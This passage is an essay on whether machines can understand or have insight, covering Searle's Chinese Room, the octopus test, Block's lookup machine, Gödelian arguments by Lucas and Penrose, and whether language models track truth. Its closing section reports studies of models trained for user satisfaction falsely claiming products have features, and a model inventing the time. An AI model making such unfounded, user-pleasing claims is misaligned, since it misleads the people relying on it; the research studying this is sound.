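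The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out Searle's logic. If the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would come to understand Chinese. Searle could run it without coming to understand Chinese, so the program is not enough. This conclusion is much weaker than premise 3, because Searle denied only that a system could understand *solely* because it runs a program. He regarded brains as machines that think, and he considered it an empirical question whether something made of other materials could think too.

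The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one component, and the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and still understand no Chinese. But as the philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out, something inside a person can have an ability that the person lacks. Part of a fielder's brain might solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though the fielder couldn't solve them on paper.

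David Cole developed this thought into the virtual mind reply. Suppose people outside the room ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies won't give Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, that mind isn't Searle's, so his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against its existence. Cole also imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and understood only Chinese. Their ignorance of English would not show that he, whose mind they collectively produce, didn't understand it.

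Searle found it absurd to suppose that a man and some bits of paper could together understand a language. He also objected that at some level of description even a stomach processes information, so the systems reply risks implying that minds are everywhere. Neither remark justifies the step from "Searle doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands". But the replies give no positive reason to think that anything in the room understands. The two sides disagree about whether understanding depends on how a system is organised or on what it is physically able to do. Searle said that water pipes arranged to copy every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would still lack the brain's "causal properties", but he didn't say which properties matter.

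### The octopus test

Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it could learn what hamburgers are. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, treat the connection to the world as what matters, and argue that a system that learns only from text cannot have it.

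Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Intents usually concern something outside language. A learner that has seen only expressions has therefore seen none of the intents paired with them, and more text would not supply them.

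In Bender and Koller's example, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what one of them will say next. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. The other islander then describes a coconut catapult she has invented. The octopus has never encountered coconuts or rope, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her, she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

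Current models give much better advice about bears. Many have also learned from more than text, including images and people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning if its training data connected expressions to something else, so their argument doesn't support premise 3 for machines in general.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give the most substantial reply for systems that learn only from text. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, they object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference to objects is the key to meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", though there are none, and "perpetual motion machine", though there could not be any. Nobody has considered everything that might count as a postage stamp, which could be made of glass or be larger than a house, but people can work out what would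 count because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill think that meaning consists mainly in such relations between concepts, and that text carries information about them because people's concepts shaped the text. The octopus does lack something, since it couldn't pick out a coconut, but people who didn't know that water is H₂O also lacked something, and the word "water" still meant something to them.

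This reply has some experimental support. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the lists of numbers that text models use to represent words onto those that vision models derive from images, accurately enough to find the right visual concept for a word. If so, text preserves much of the structure of the visible world. However, researchers supply the map, and an octopus without it still could not recognise a coconut.

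Part of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that on Bender and Koller's definition, a translation program could learn a rich model of the world from language alone, use it to interpret every sentence, and still work without meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, the way each phrase presents the planet. A language model's representations might have sense even if they lacked reference.

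The octopus is better placed to understand mathematical statements than statements about coconuts. No one can point to the number 16, and how people refer to it is itself a puzzle. A message can also contain things to count. An octopus that split a row of nine full stops into groups of one, three and five would have an instance of the odd-number theorem in front of it. Lack of contact with physical objects is therefore a weak reason to think that a system cannot comprehend arithmetic.

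### Whether language models judge anything to be true

Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, base their case on what it takes to make an assertion. Someone who sincerely says "It is raining" has judged this to be true. A speaker with weaker grounds would say "It must be raining" or "It may be raining", and it would be odd to say either while watching the rain fall. Giannakidou and Mari call this assessment of truth a veridicality judgement. It draws on the information available to the speaker, C, and on the speaker's beliefs and preferences, B. They write the strength of the resulting commitment to a statement p as μ(p | C ∩ B).

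In their view, ChatGPT has plenty of C but no B, because it has no perspective of its own. Because it also has no contact with the world, it can't check statements against it, and the closest it could come to a concept of truth is whatever occurs most often in its data. It therefore doesn't judge whether statements are true, and it can't lie, because a liar has to know the truth and decide to hide it. If this is right, a language model couldn't meet the third condition of the working definition of insight, because it would never *accept* anything.

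The claim about preferences has little force here, by Giannakidou and Mari's own account. They say a speaker's likes and dislikes affect whether the speaker will call *War and Peace* a masterpiece, but play no role in whether someone has read it. Preferences matter even less to the sum of the first four odd numbers. The remaining claim, that systems lack contact with the world, is true only of some systems. A model with access to a camera can check for rain, and one that can run programs can check a sum.

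Experiments can test the claim that truth could only be frequency for a language model. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small model. The classifier separated true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. The model therefore contained information about truth, but the researchers had to build the classifier to extract it, and the result does not show whether the model used that information to produce its statements.

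### From right answers to insight

People impressed by a machine's results sometimes argue in the opposite direction. They say the machine must have insight, because only something with insight could give right answers and good explanations over a wide range of questions. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described a machine that shows what is wrong with this inference.

Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one side's contributions are sensible. They might judge what is sensible by asking what his imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the questioner replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the next one, and so on. It can respond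 sensibly to anything for an hour. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

The same machine could explain the L-shaped borders perfectly, and could say what happens with even numbers or a missing corner dot if its programmers had anticipated those questions. It would display every ability on Hills's list without grasping anything. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, a good enough questioner could discover the lack from the machine's answers alone. Block considered one such question, about the latest news, and replied that an intelligent person can be badly out of date.

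The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block assumed, by his own account arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, so there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. This is a good reply against a definition, but someone who wants to know how an existing machine produces its answers can ignore explanations that require an impossible amount of storage.

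A program of a few hundred lines that correctly multiplies any two ten-digit numbers can't be looking up the products, so it must exploit some structure in multiplication. There are 9 × 10⁹ ten-digit numbers, so a table of the products of any two of them would need about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ entries. At roughly eight bytes per entry, it would fill more than 600 million one-terabyte disks, or about half as many if it left out repetitions such as 7 × 5 after 5 × 7. A table with a trillion entries would cover only about one pair in 81 million, so it would almost certainly fail on the first pair chosen at random.

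Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, used this kind of reasoning against Searle. He imagined a person who has never learned to add and who receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every total would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of digits and four short procedures for working through the columns would be enough to produce the totals. Levesque argued that anyone who memorised the pamphlet would really be adding, and that Searle had no right to assume that a book could enable its reader to produce perfect Chinese without teaching them Chinese.

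Levesque concedes that the reader of the pamphlet might never have heard of addition and need not connect the marks with numbers. Such a reader knows how to add but doesn't comprehend the statement that the total is correct. The example therefore shows that getting the sums right requires a procedure suited to addition. It doesn't support the further claim that a book for Chinese would have to provide comprehension and not just a more complicated procedure.

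### Whether exploiting structure is grasping a reason

School multiplication works because one can split a number into parts, multiply each part by the other number and add the results. For example, 47 × 36 is 47 × 30 + 47 × 6, or 1,410 + 282, which is 1,692. A program that multiplies this way depends on the reason the answer is right. Is that enough for the program to grasp the reason?

A nineteenth-century method of multiplication suggests that a person or program can exploit mathematical structure without understanding it. People who multiplied often could buy printed tables of quarter squares, which list n²/4 with any fraction dropped. To multiply 47 by 36, they looked up the sum of the two numbers, 83, and found 1,722. Then they looked up the difference, 11, and found 30. Subtracting gives 1,692. The method works because (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab, but a clerk could use it for years without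 knowing this. A program could use the same method without grasping why it works. For ten-digit numbers, the table would need about 2 × 10¹⁰ entries, which would fit on an ordinary computer.

Someone who understands why the school method works can get 48 × 36 from 47 × 36 by adding one more 36. They can also apply the same idea to areas or algebra, and can tell which steps would have to change if people counted in eights instead of tens. The multiplication program starts from scratch each time and has no way to do the other things. The programmer understood why the method works and used that understanding to write the program.

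The structure that a system exploits may not belong to the subject it writes about. Block imagined a computer that simulates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. It would need no giant table and would produce excellent philosophy, but Block thought it would be doing physics. Not everyone will agree, since the simulated philosopher might be thinking. Still, an argument from size can show only that a system relies on some regularity, not which one.

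Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets a lower standard for understanding. On this account, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks neural networks often meet this standard, though their understanding is "fractured" because their internal models match the target's own terms poorly and do little to unify different facts. The L-shapes help a person largely by unifying facts. A network could therefore understand something in Freeborn's sense and still lack the grasp that insight requires.

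Daniel Dennett calls this kind of success "competence without comprehension", an idea he took from Darwin and Turing. Natural selection produces well-designed animals without understanding design, and a perfect calculating machine need not know what arithmetic is. Termites build elaborate mounds though no termite has a plan of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing wrote instructions for people who did calculations by hand for wartime codebreaking, and they didn't need to know what the calculations were for.

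The phrase is a useful warning against inferring insight from success. But Dennett thought that comprehension was itself made of competences, built up in layers, and that it came in degrees. He didn't think it was a separate ingredient that competent machines lack. People comprehend things even though none of their neurons do. So defending premise 3 on the grounds that a computer's parts only follow rules would also mean denying comprehension to brains.

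### What evidence would decide premise 3

If comprehension comes in degrees, it is useful to ask how much a given system comprehends, and of which statements. The history of one test shows how hard this is to measure. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, from 2021, describes pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster" and the same sentence with "slower". The program must say what "it" refers to. In 2016 the best program in a competition was right 58 per cent of the time, and within about five years language models reached 97 per cent on one set of sentences. But a model can get the "faster" sentence right merely because sports cars and speed often occur together in text. When researchers gave credit only if a model got both sentences of a pair right, models did much worse than people.

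Those models are now old, but the method is still good. Consider the statements "The sum of the first n odd numbers is n²" and "The sum of the odd numbers up to n is n²". They look almost the same, but the second is false for every n above 1. For n = 5, the sum is 1 + 3 + 5, which is 9, not 25. Now suppose a hall has one seat in the first row, three in the second, five in the third and so on. The claim that the number of seats is always the number of rows multiplied by itself shares few words with the theorem but states the same fact. A system that comprehends the theorem should tell the first two statements apart and recognise that the third restates the theorem, even in wordings that nobody has used before. If its answers depend on the wording instead, that is good evidence for premise 3 as applied to that system and that statement.

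How much a good test result would prove depends on one's theory of understanding. Bender and Koller would want the system to connect words with things, for instance by picking out the right pattern of dots from a set of photographs. Piantadosi and Hill think researchers have to examine how the system's internal states relate to one another, because neither the training data nor the architecture can settle the matter. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that researchers ask similar questions about animals and infants. There too, they have to choose tests before they agree on a definition. Searle would have accepted none of these results, since a person following rules could in principle produce the same answers. Anyone who agrees with him has to say which causal powers brains have and the machine lacks, and then look for them.

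## Whether Gödel's theorem shows that only minds can see certain truths

Searle and Block both allowed that a machine without understanding might give the same answers as a person. Others have argued from mathematical logic that this is impossible, because every machine misses some truth of arithmetic that people can see. Their argument combines a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 with a claim about what people can see, and nearly all the dispute is about that claim.

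### The theorem and its condition

A formal system F consists of axioms and rules exact enough for a program to check whether any text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction. PA proves the odd-number theorem, for instance. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. Whether y is the code number of a proof of formula number x then becomes a question about numbers, which a long calculation can settle. He also found a way to construct a statement G, with code number g, that is equivalent to this:

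*For every number y, y is not the code number of a proof in F of formula number g.*

Since formula number g is G itself, G is true exactly when F does not prove G.

Suppose F did prove G. The proof would have some code number p, and F could prove by calculation that p encodes a proof of G. F would then prove both G and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. F is in much the same position as the adding program. For each individual number, F can prove that the number does not encode a proof of G, but it can't prove that this holds for every number.

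This reasoning needs the assumption that F is consistent. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent F would prove G along with everything else, and G would be false. What the reasoning establishes is "if F is consistent, then G". It uses only elementary facts about code numbers, and PA can reproduce it. As Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, sets out, PA proves

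Con(F) → G,

where Con(F) is the arithmetical statement that no number encodes a proof in F of 0 = 1. Any F that includes PA proves this conditional too. If F could also prove Con(F), it would be one step from G, so a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA also proves the converse, G → Con(F), because an inconsistent system proves everything and so would prove G.

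Anyone who accepts PA, then, must accept that G is true exactly if F is consistent. Most mathematicians think they know that PA itself is consistent. Its axioms are true of the whole numbers and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so it never proves 0 = 1. Other systems are much harder to judge. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) gives the example of PA with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that no whole number has a certain property, which a calculation can check for any given number. If the hypothesis were false, some number would have the property, PA could verify this, and the enlarged system would contradict itself. If the hypothesis is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. In 2018 a patient person could have written down the system's Gödel sentence, but nobody knew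 whether it was true. The computer-checked proof of the hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 settled the question.

### Turing's objector and Gödel's disjunction

In 1950, Turing discussed what he called the mathematical objection. He had already proved a theorem similar to Gödel's that applies directly to machines. It implies that any machine that answers yes-or-no questions will give a wrong answer, or no answer, to certain questions about machines. The objection is that the human intellect has no such limit, so no machine can equal it.

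Turing accepted the theorem but replied that people had asserted the human advantage "without any sort of proof". He admitted that catching a machine in an unavoidable error gives "a certain feeling of superiority". But he noted that people often give wrong answers too, and that each victory is over only one machine. A cleverer machine might answer the same question correctly. For example, adding the Gödel sentence G to the system F as an axiom produces a stronger system that proves G in one line, although the stronger system has a new Gödel sentence.

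Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Koellner restates it with three collections of statements. F contains the theorems of some formal system, T contains all mathematical truths, and K contains everything an idealised human mind could prove with unlimited time and without making mistakes. Everything in K is assumed to be true. If some F contained exactly the same statements as K, F would be consistent, so its Gödel sentence G would be true but missing from F, and therefore from K. The negation of G would be false, so K would not contain it either. G would then be a truth that no human being could prove or refute.

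Gödel concluded that either no machine matches the human mind in mathematics or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, and possibly both. He believed the first and rejected the second, but claimed to have proved only that at least one is true. For all he had shown, a machine might produce exactly the mathematical truths that people can know. People could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was true, because they would then know that its Gödel sentence was true, and the machine could not produce that sentence. Gödel added that a mind equivalent to such a machine would mistake its inability to understand itself for boundlessness.

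One person's lifetime output is finite, so a large enough stored table could reproduce it. Lucas, who argued that minds are not machines, replied that the question is what a person could do, not what the person has done. That is reasonable, but it means the argument is about an idealised mathematician whose abilities nobody can observe.

### Lucas and the word "see"

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed what Gödel had not. His argument has three premises:

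1. Every machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. A person can see that G is true.

Lucas concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. The claim about insight depends on his premise that a person can see that G, the Gödel sentence of a formal system F, is true. But anyone who follows Gödel's proof sees only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and a machine that prints the theorems of F will print that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person also has to know that F is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas's paper appeared.

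Lucas thought of his argument as a procedure. Whenever someone names a machine and says that the mind is equivalent to it, he produces that machine's Gödel sentence. If they add the sentence to the machine, he produces the Gödel sentence of the expanded machine. But to succeed every time, he would have to be able to tell whether any given formal system is consistent. As Koellner points out, no machine can do that, so assuming that people can already assumes the argument's conclusion.

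Lucas replied that people are not inconsistent machines, because they try to remove the contradictions they notice in their beliefs and do not affirm everything, as an inconsistent machine would. However, a machine could contain a contradiction that it never used, or follow a logic in which contradictions do not imply everything. Lucas also mentioned that Gerhard Gentzen had proved the consistency of elementary arithmetic using methods from outside it. But those methods have to be consistent too, and it is hard to see how people could step outside all of their own methods of reasoning. Finally, he suggested that thinking may require people to assume that they are consistent, but that assumption could be false even if they cannot avoid it.

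C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence that limits Lucas in the way G limits a machine: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. So if he is consistent, he can't assert it, which makes it true, and other people can assert it without contradicting themselves. The parallel with arithmetic isn't exact, but the example makes it hard to believe that being unable to assert a truth about oneself always shows a lack of insight.

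A machine can also produce Gödel sentences. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, notes that a robot could apply the construction to its own system or to its opponent's. The two sides can then keep adding Gödel sentences, collect infinitely many of them into one system, and start again. Logicians number these later stages with transfinite ordinals. Going beyond a given stage requires a notation for the ordinals and a proof that the notation puts them in a proper order. No single mechanical procedure covers every case, but nobody has shown that people have a general method either. McCarthy found it implausible that what humans can think depends heavily on such advanced questions.

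### Penrose on knowable soundness

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He wanted to show that conscious understanding is not computation. His version concerns programs that never stop. Suppose program A examines a program and an input, and stops only if it has established that the program would run forever on that input. Let k be the program that takes any program n and has A examine n with n as its input. Running k on k is then the same computation as A examining k with k as its input. If this computation stopped, A would have established that it never stops, which is impossible if A is sound. So it never stops, and A never establishes this, but anyone who knows that A is sound can work out that it never stops.

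Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. His critics largely accept this, which follows from what Gödel said in 1951. Someone who thinks the mind is a machine can still hold that its algorithm is sound but nobody can know that it is, or that the algorithm is not sound. Penrose argued against both views.

Penrose thought people could recognise that their own algorithm was sound by breaking it down into axioms and rules. They would find the axioms obviously true, and mathematicians would hardly rely on rules they considered dubious. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that the algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain, a huge program that works on a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can always find axioms and rules that give the same results, but the rules may be as complicated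 as the original program. A mathematician can find each step of a proof obvious without knowing whether the brain processes that make steps seem obvious are always right. Chalmers notes that neural networks are a similar case because they do not divide into axioms and rules of inference.

Penrose (1996) replied to his critics that an algorithm could be sound without anyone being able to know it, but he called this far-fetched because the algorithm would have to deal correctly with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and answering those made no difference to whether human ancestors survived. He thought natural selection more probably favoured a general ability to understand. That may well be right, but it supports his conclusion only if general understanding is not itself a kind of computation, which is the point in dispute.

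*Penrose is Wrong* (McDermott, 1995) defends the possibility that the mind's algorithm is not sound. Mathematicians do make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody published the mistake for eleven years. McDermott's more important point is that a computer and a mathematical theory are formal systems in different senses. A program that answered every statement P with "P and not-P" would constantly contradict itself, but its rules of operation would be consistent, because they never put the machine in two states at once. This is Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. If someone showed McDermott a program and told him it was his mind, he would have no reason to think its conclusions were always true.

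Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he was concerned with what they can perceive in principle. He asked how people could even approach a non-computational ideal if they were computers. But a program can approach an ideal that no program can reach. For example, it can identify more and more computations that never stop, though it can never identify them all. If Penrose's argument applies only to the ideal, real mathematicians could be fallible machines that try to reach it.

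Feferman raised a different problem, that Penrose used "sound" in two senses. Sometimes he meant that a system proves no false statement of the form "this computation never stops", which for systems containing PA is the same as being consistent. Elsewhere he meant that all its arithmetical theorems are true. A system can be sound in the first sense but not the second. If PA is consistent, then PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent, because PA cannot prove the axiom's negation, but the axiom is false. Penrose accepted the correction and said the weaker sense was enough for his argument.

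Feferman thought that this and other slips did not by themselves undermine Penrose's case. He objected mainly to Penrose's account that people recognise G as true by understanding what F is about and seeing that its axioms are true. Logicians can also show that F is consistent if some other system is, and they may have better reasons to trust that other system. They can then accept G without deciding whether everything F proves about infinite sets is true. Feferman himself considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, since mathematicians do not find proofs by generating them one after another. But he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this conviction.

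### Penrose's new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound. Let "I am F" mean that F captures every method of proof available to people, and let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. A mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
2. F′ is then sound too, because it adds only a truth to F.
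3. So the Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just shown that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If I am F, F can prove this conditional as well.
5. F′ includes F and has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 3, so I am not F.

The same reasoning seems to work for every F. Chalmers considered this argument much more challenging than Penrose's earlier one, but he argued that the contradiction comes from the mathematician's certainty of being sound, and that it arises even without assuming that the mind is a machine.

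Chalmers's proof adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb. It uses a sentence H that is equivalent to "I do not believe H". A reasoner that is certain its beliefs are consistent can argue: "If I believed H, I would also believe that I don't believe H, because the two are equivalent. But I know what I believe, so I would also believe that I do believe H. My beliefs would then be contradictory, and they aren't, so I don't believe H." That conclusion is equivalent to H, so the reasoner now believes H, which makes its beliefs contradictory. The argument assumes that the reasoner can do basic arithmetic, draw simple inferences and keep track of its own beliefs, but not that it is a computer. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound, but cannot be unassailably certain that they are.

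Penrose replied that a mind can trust itself if the trust covers only statements that some particular computation never stops. He described an imaginary oracle that announces the truth about every such statement. The oracle could consistently believe that all of its announcements were true, because H is not a statement of this kind and the oracle would never have to announce it.

This saves the oracle, but it is much less clear that it saves the argument. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern reconstructs the argument using two principles: whatever people can prove is true, and once someone has proved a statement, people can also prove that it is provable. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed that these principles contradict each other if they apply to all statements, including statements about provability. Restricting them to arithmetic would remove the contradiction, but step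 4 needs the statement "if I am F, then G(F′) is true", which is partly about what people can prove and so would fall outside the restriction. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro likewise finds that the usual restrictions either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or require assumptions that his opponents can reject.

### What logicians have proved about the disjunction

Koellner writes down principles for provability and truth and asks what follows from them. In his first paper he is deliberately generous to Lucas and Penrose and assumes an idealised mind, since the more powerful the mind, the easier it should be to show that it surpasses every machine. This mind knows every truth of pure logic, though most of them are too long for anyone to read. It also draws every consequence of what it knows, is never wrong, and, whenever it knows something, knows that it knows it.

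Gödel's disjunction follows from these principles, so in this setting he was right to call it a mathematically established fact. What else follows depends on a distinction. To state it, let F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on list all formal systems, and let K(…) mean that the idealised mind can prove the statement in brackets.

| Claim | In symbols | Consistent with the principles? |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the mind can prove | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes |
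| The mind can prove that some machine does so | K(∃e (K = Fₑ)) | Yes |
| There is a particular machine of which the mind can prove this | ∃e K(K = Fₑ) | No |

William Reinhardt proved the results in the first and last rows of the table, and Timothy Carlson proved the more difficult result in the middle row. These principles allow a mind to know that it is equivalent to some machine without knowing which one, just as someone can know that one of the tickets in a lottery will win without knowing which. Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have confused the claim that no mind can identify itself with a particular machine, which these principles establish, with the claim that no machine is equivalent to the mind.

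Penrose's new argument needs concepts of truth and provability that can apply to statements about truth and provability. Gödel had hoped that a good theory of such concepts would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner tests the argument in one such theory, DTK, which blocks paradoxes by treating some statements as indeterminate. DTK implies that people can know a statement only if it is determinate. Gödel's disjunction is still provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there. Neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted in DTK, even with stronger principles about provability. Koellner also gives reasons to doubt that another plausible theory of truth would help. A new principle about human reasoning could still settle the matter, but it would need support from something other than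 Gödel's theorem.

In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2024) prove somewhat more in DTK. They show that if a formal system matched the human mind on arithmetic, people could know some statement outside pure arithmetic that the system could not derive. They argue that mind and machine must differ in that sense. But their result also allows for a machine that surpasses people in arithmetic, in which case people could not know that it was consistent. They also infer that minds and machines work in profoundly different ways, which doesn't follow from a difference in what each can prove. For example, PA and PA with its Gödel sentence added have different theorems, but the same program could generate either set from the appropriate axioms.

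### Missing truths and reasons for known ones

The theorem does limit what machines can produce. A program that prints only the theorems of a consistent F will never print F's Gödel sentence. If Lean is consistent, its kernel will never accept a proof from Lean's own axioms that Lean is consistent, whether a person or a language model wrote it. But a language model, like a mathematician, can still write in English that Lean is consistent, and the model's English statements aren't guaranteed to be consistent with each other. The theorem therefore applies much more directly to the model's accepted Lean proofs than to everything it writes.

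We can infer very little about a system's insight into the truths it proves from its failure to prove some truth about code numbers. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and a machine confined to PA might prove this whether or not it grasps how L-shaped borders of dots fit together to make a square. A child who understands the borders has insight into the theorem without having heard of Gödel, and would still have it if her mind turned out to have a Gödel sentence it could not prove.

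A system could surpass every machine and every formal system and still lack insight. Penrose's oracle would output truths that no program could list in full, but it might work like an infinite version of the stored table, with an entry for every computation and no reason for any of them. It would then produce truths without understanding why any of them were true.

A machine that starts from stronger axioms than those of Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove. For example, a program working in set theory can print the argument that PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers and that its rules preserve truth. A mathematician may accept that PA is consistent because of the same argument. Whether the program grasps the argument or merely produces it depends on how it arrived at the proof, as in the example of the sum of the odd numbers.

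## How far language models track the truth of what they say

Gödel's theorem is compatible with a machine that misses some truths but is right about almost everything people ask it, and language models often look like such machines. But in 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of what it writes, even when it is right. On their view, its true answers are a by-product of generating text that sounds convincing.

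### Indifference to truth

Hicks and colleagues called ChatGPT's output bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, a bullshitter pays no attention to the truth. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Hicks and colleagues argued that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they argued, these come from its design, and its designers built it to produce humanlike text. A record of accuracy would not refute the charge, because skilled bullshitters say many true things.

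Language models can track the truth without having intentions or caring about it, as compasses and thermometers do. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, points out that a compass needle responds only to a magnetic field, which happens to be a good guide to geographic north. Similarly, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is the one that makes the sentence true. Their accuracy varies, however. A compass is useless near the magnetic pole, and the most likely next word is a poor guide on subjects that most writers get wrong.

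Fisher restates the charge so that it doesn't depend on attitudes: a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. In October 2023, when prompted about a fictitious incident in which the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, ChatGPT gave a detailed story about a misstep, a soaking and amused photographers. In November it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of any such event. Fisher suspects that it had begun checking its answers, and concludes that models can bullshit but don't have to. The second answer is better, but two transcripts are not enough to tell whether the model had begun checking its answers or training had simply made it more likely to deny odd stories about famous people.

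The second half of the dilemma relies on an inference from what the designers rewarded to what the trained system does. Keller and Eisenmann's comparison with evolution has already shown why that inference is weak. The premise about what designers rewarded is also wrong for some newer models. DeepSeek-AI rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers, so in mathematics the truth directly affected how the model developed. Philosophers also disagree about what gives a made object its function, and Routledge (2025) distinguishes several accounts in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* Finding out whether a model's claims depend on the facts requires experiments on the finished model.

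### Training for satisfied users

Developers commonly train a model on people's preferences between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that people tend to prefer full and confident answers to "I don't know", so this training rewards fluency whether or not the model has any grounds for its answer. In one of DeVilling's examples, a model with no access to a clock tells a user that it is 3:47 pm in Tokyo, then apologises when the user points out that it can't know. DeVilling goes too far in treating truth as irrelevant to the reward, since people also mark down mistakes they notice, but the argument is much stronger for mistakes they can't notice.

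Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs. They asked a model for the probability that a statement was true, which they took as its internal belief, and compared this with whether it claimed the statement was true. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one of the first two and one of the last two, and denies the rest, r is 0 and the index is 1. A systematic liar, which denies the first two and asserts the others, also gets an index of 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs.

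Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In their main experiment, each model acted as an assistant to a shopper who wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant had a table that listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out. The figures for Llama-3-8b are the percentages of cases in which it claimed the product had the feature.

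| What the table said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

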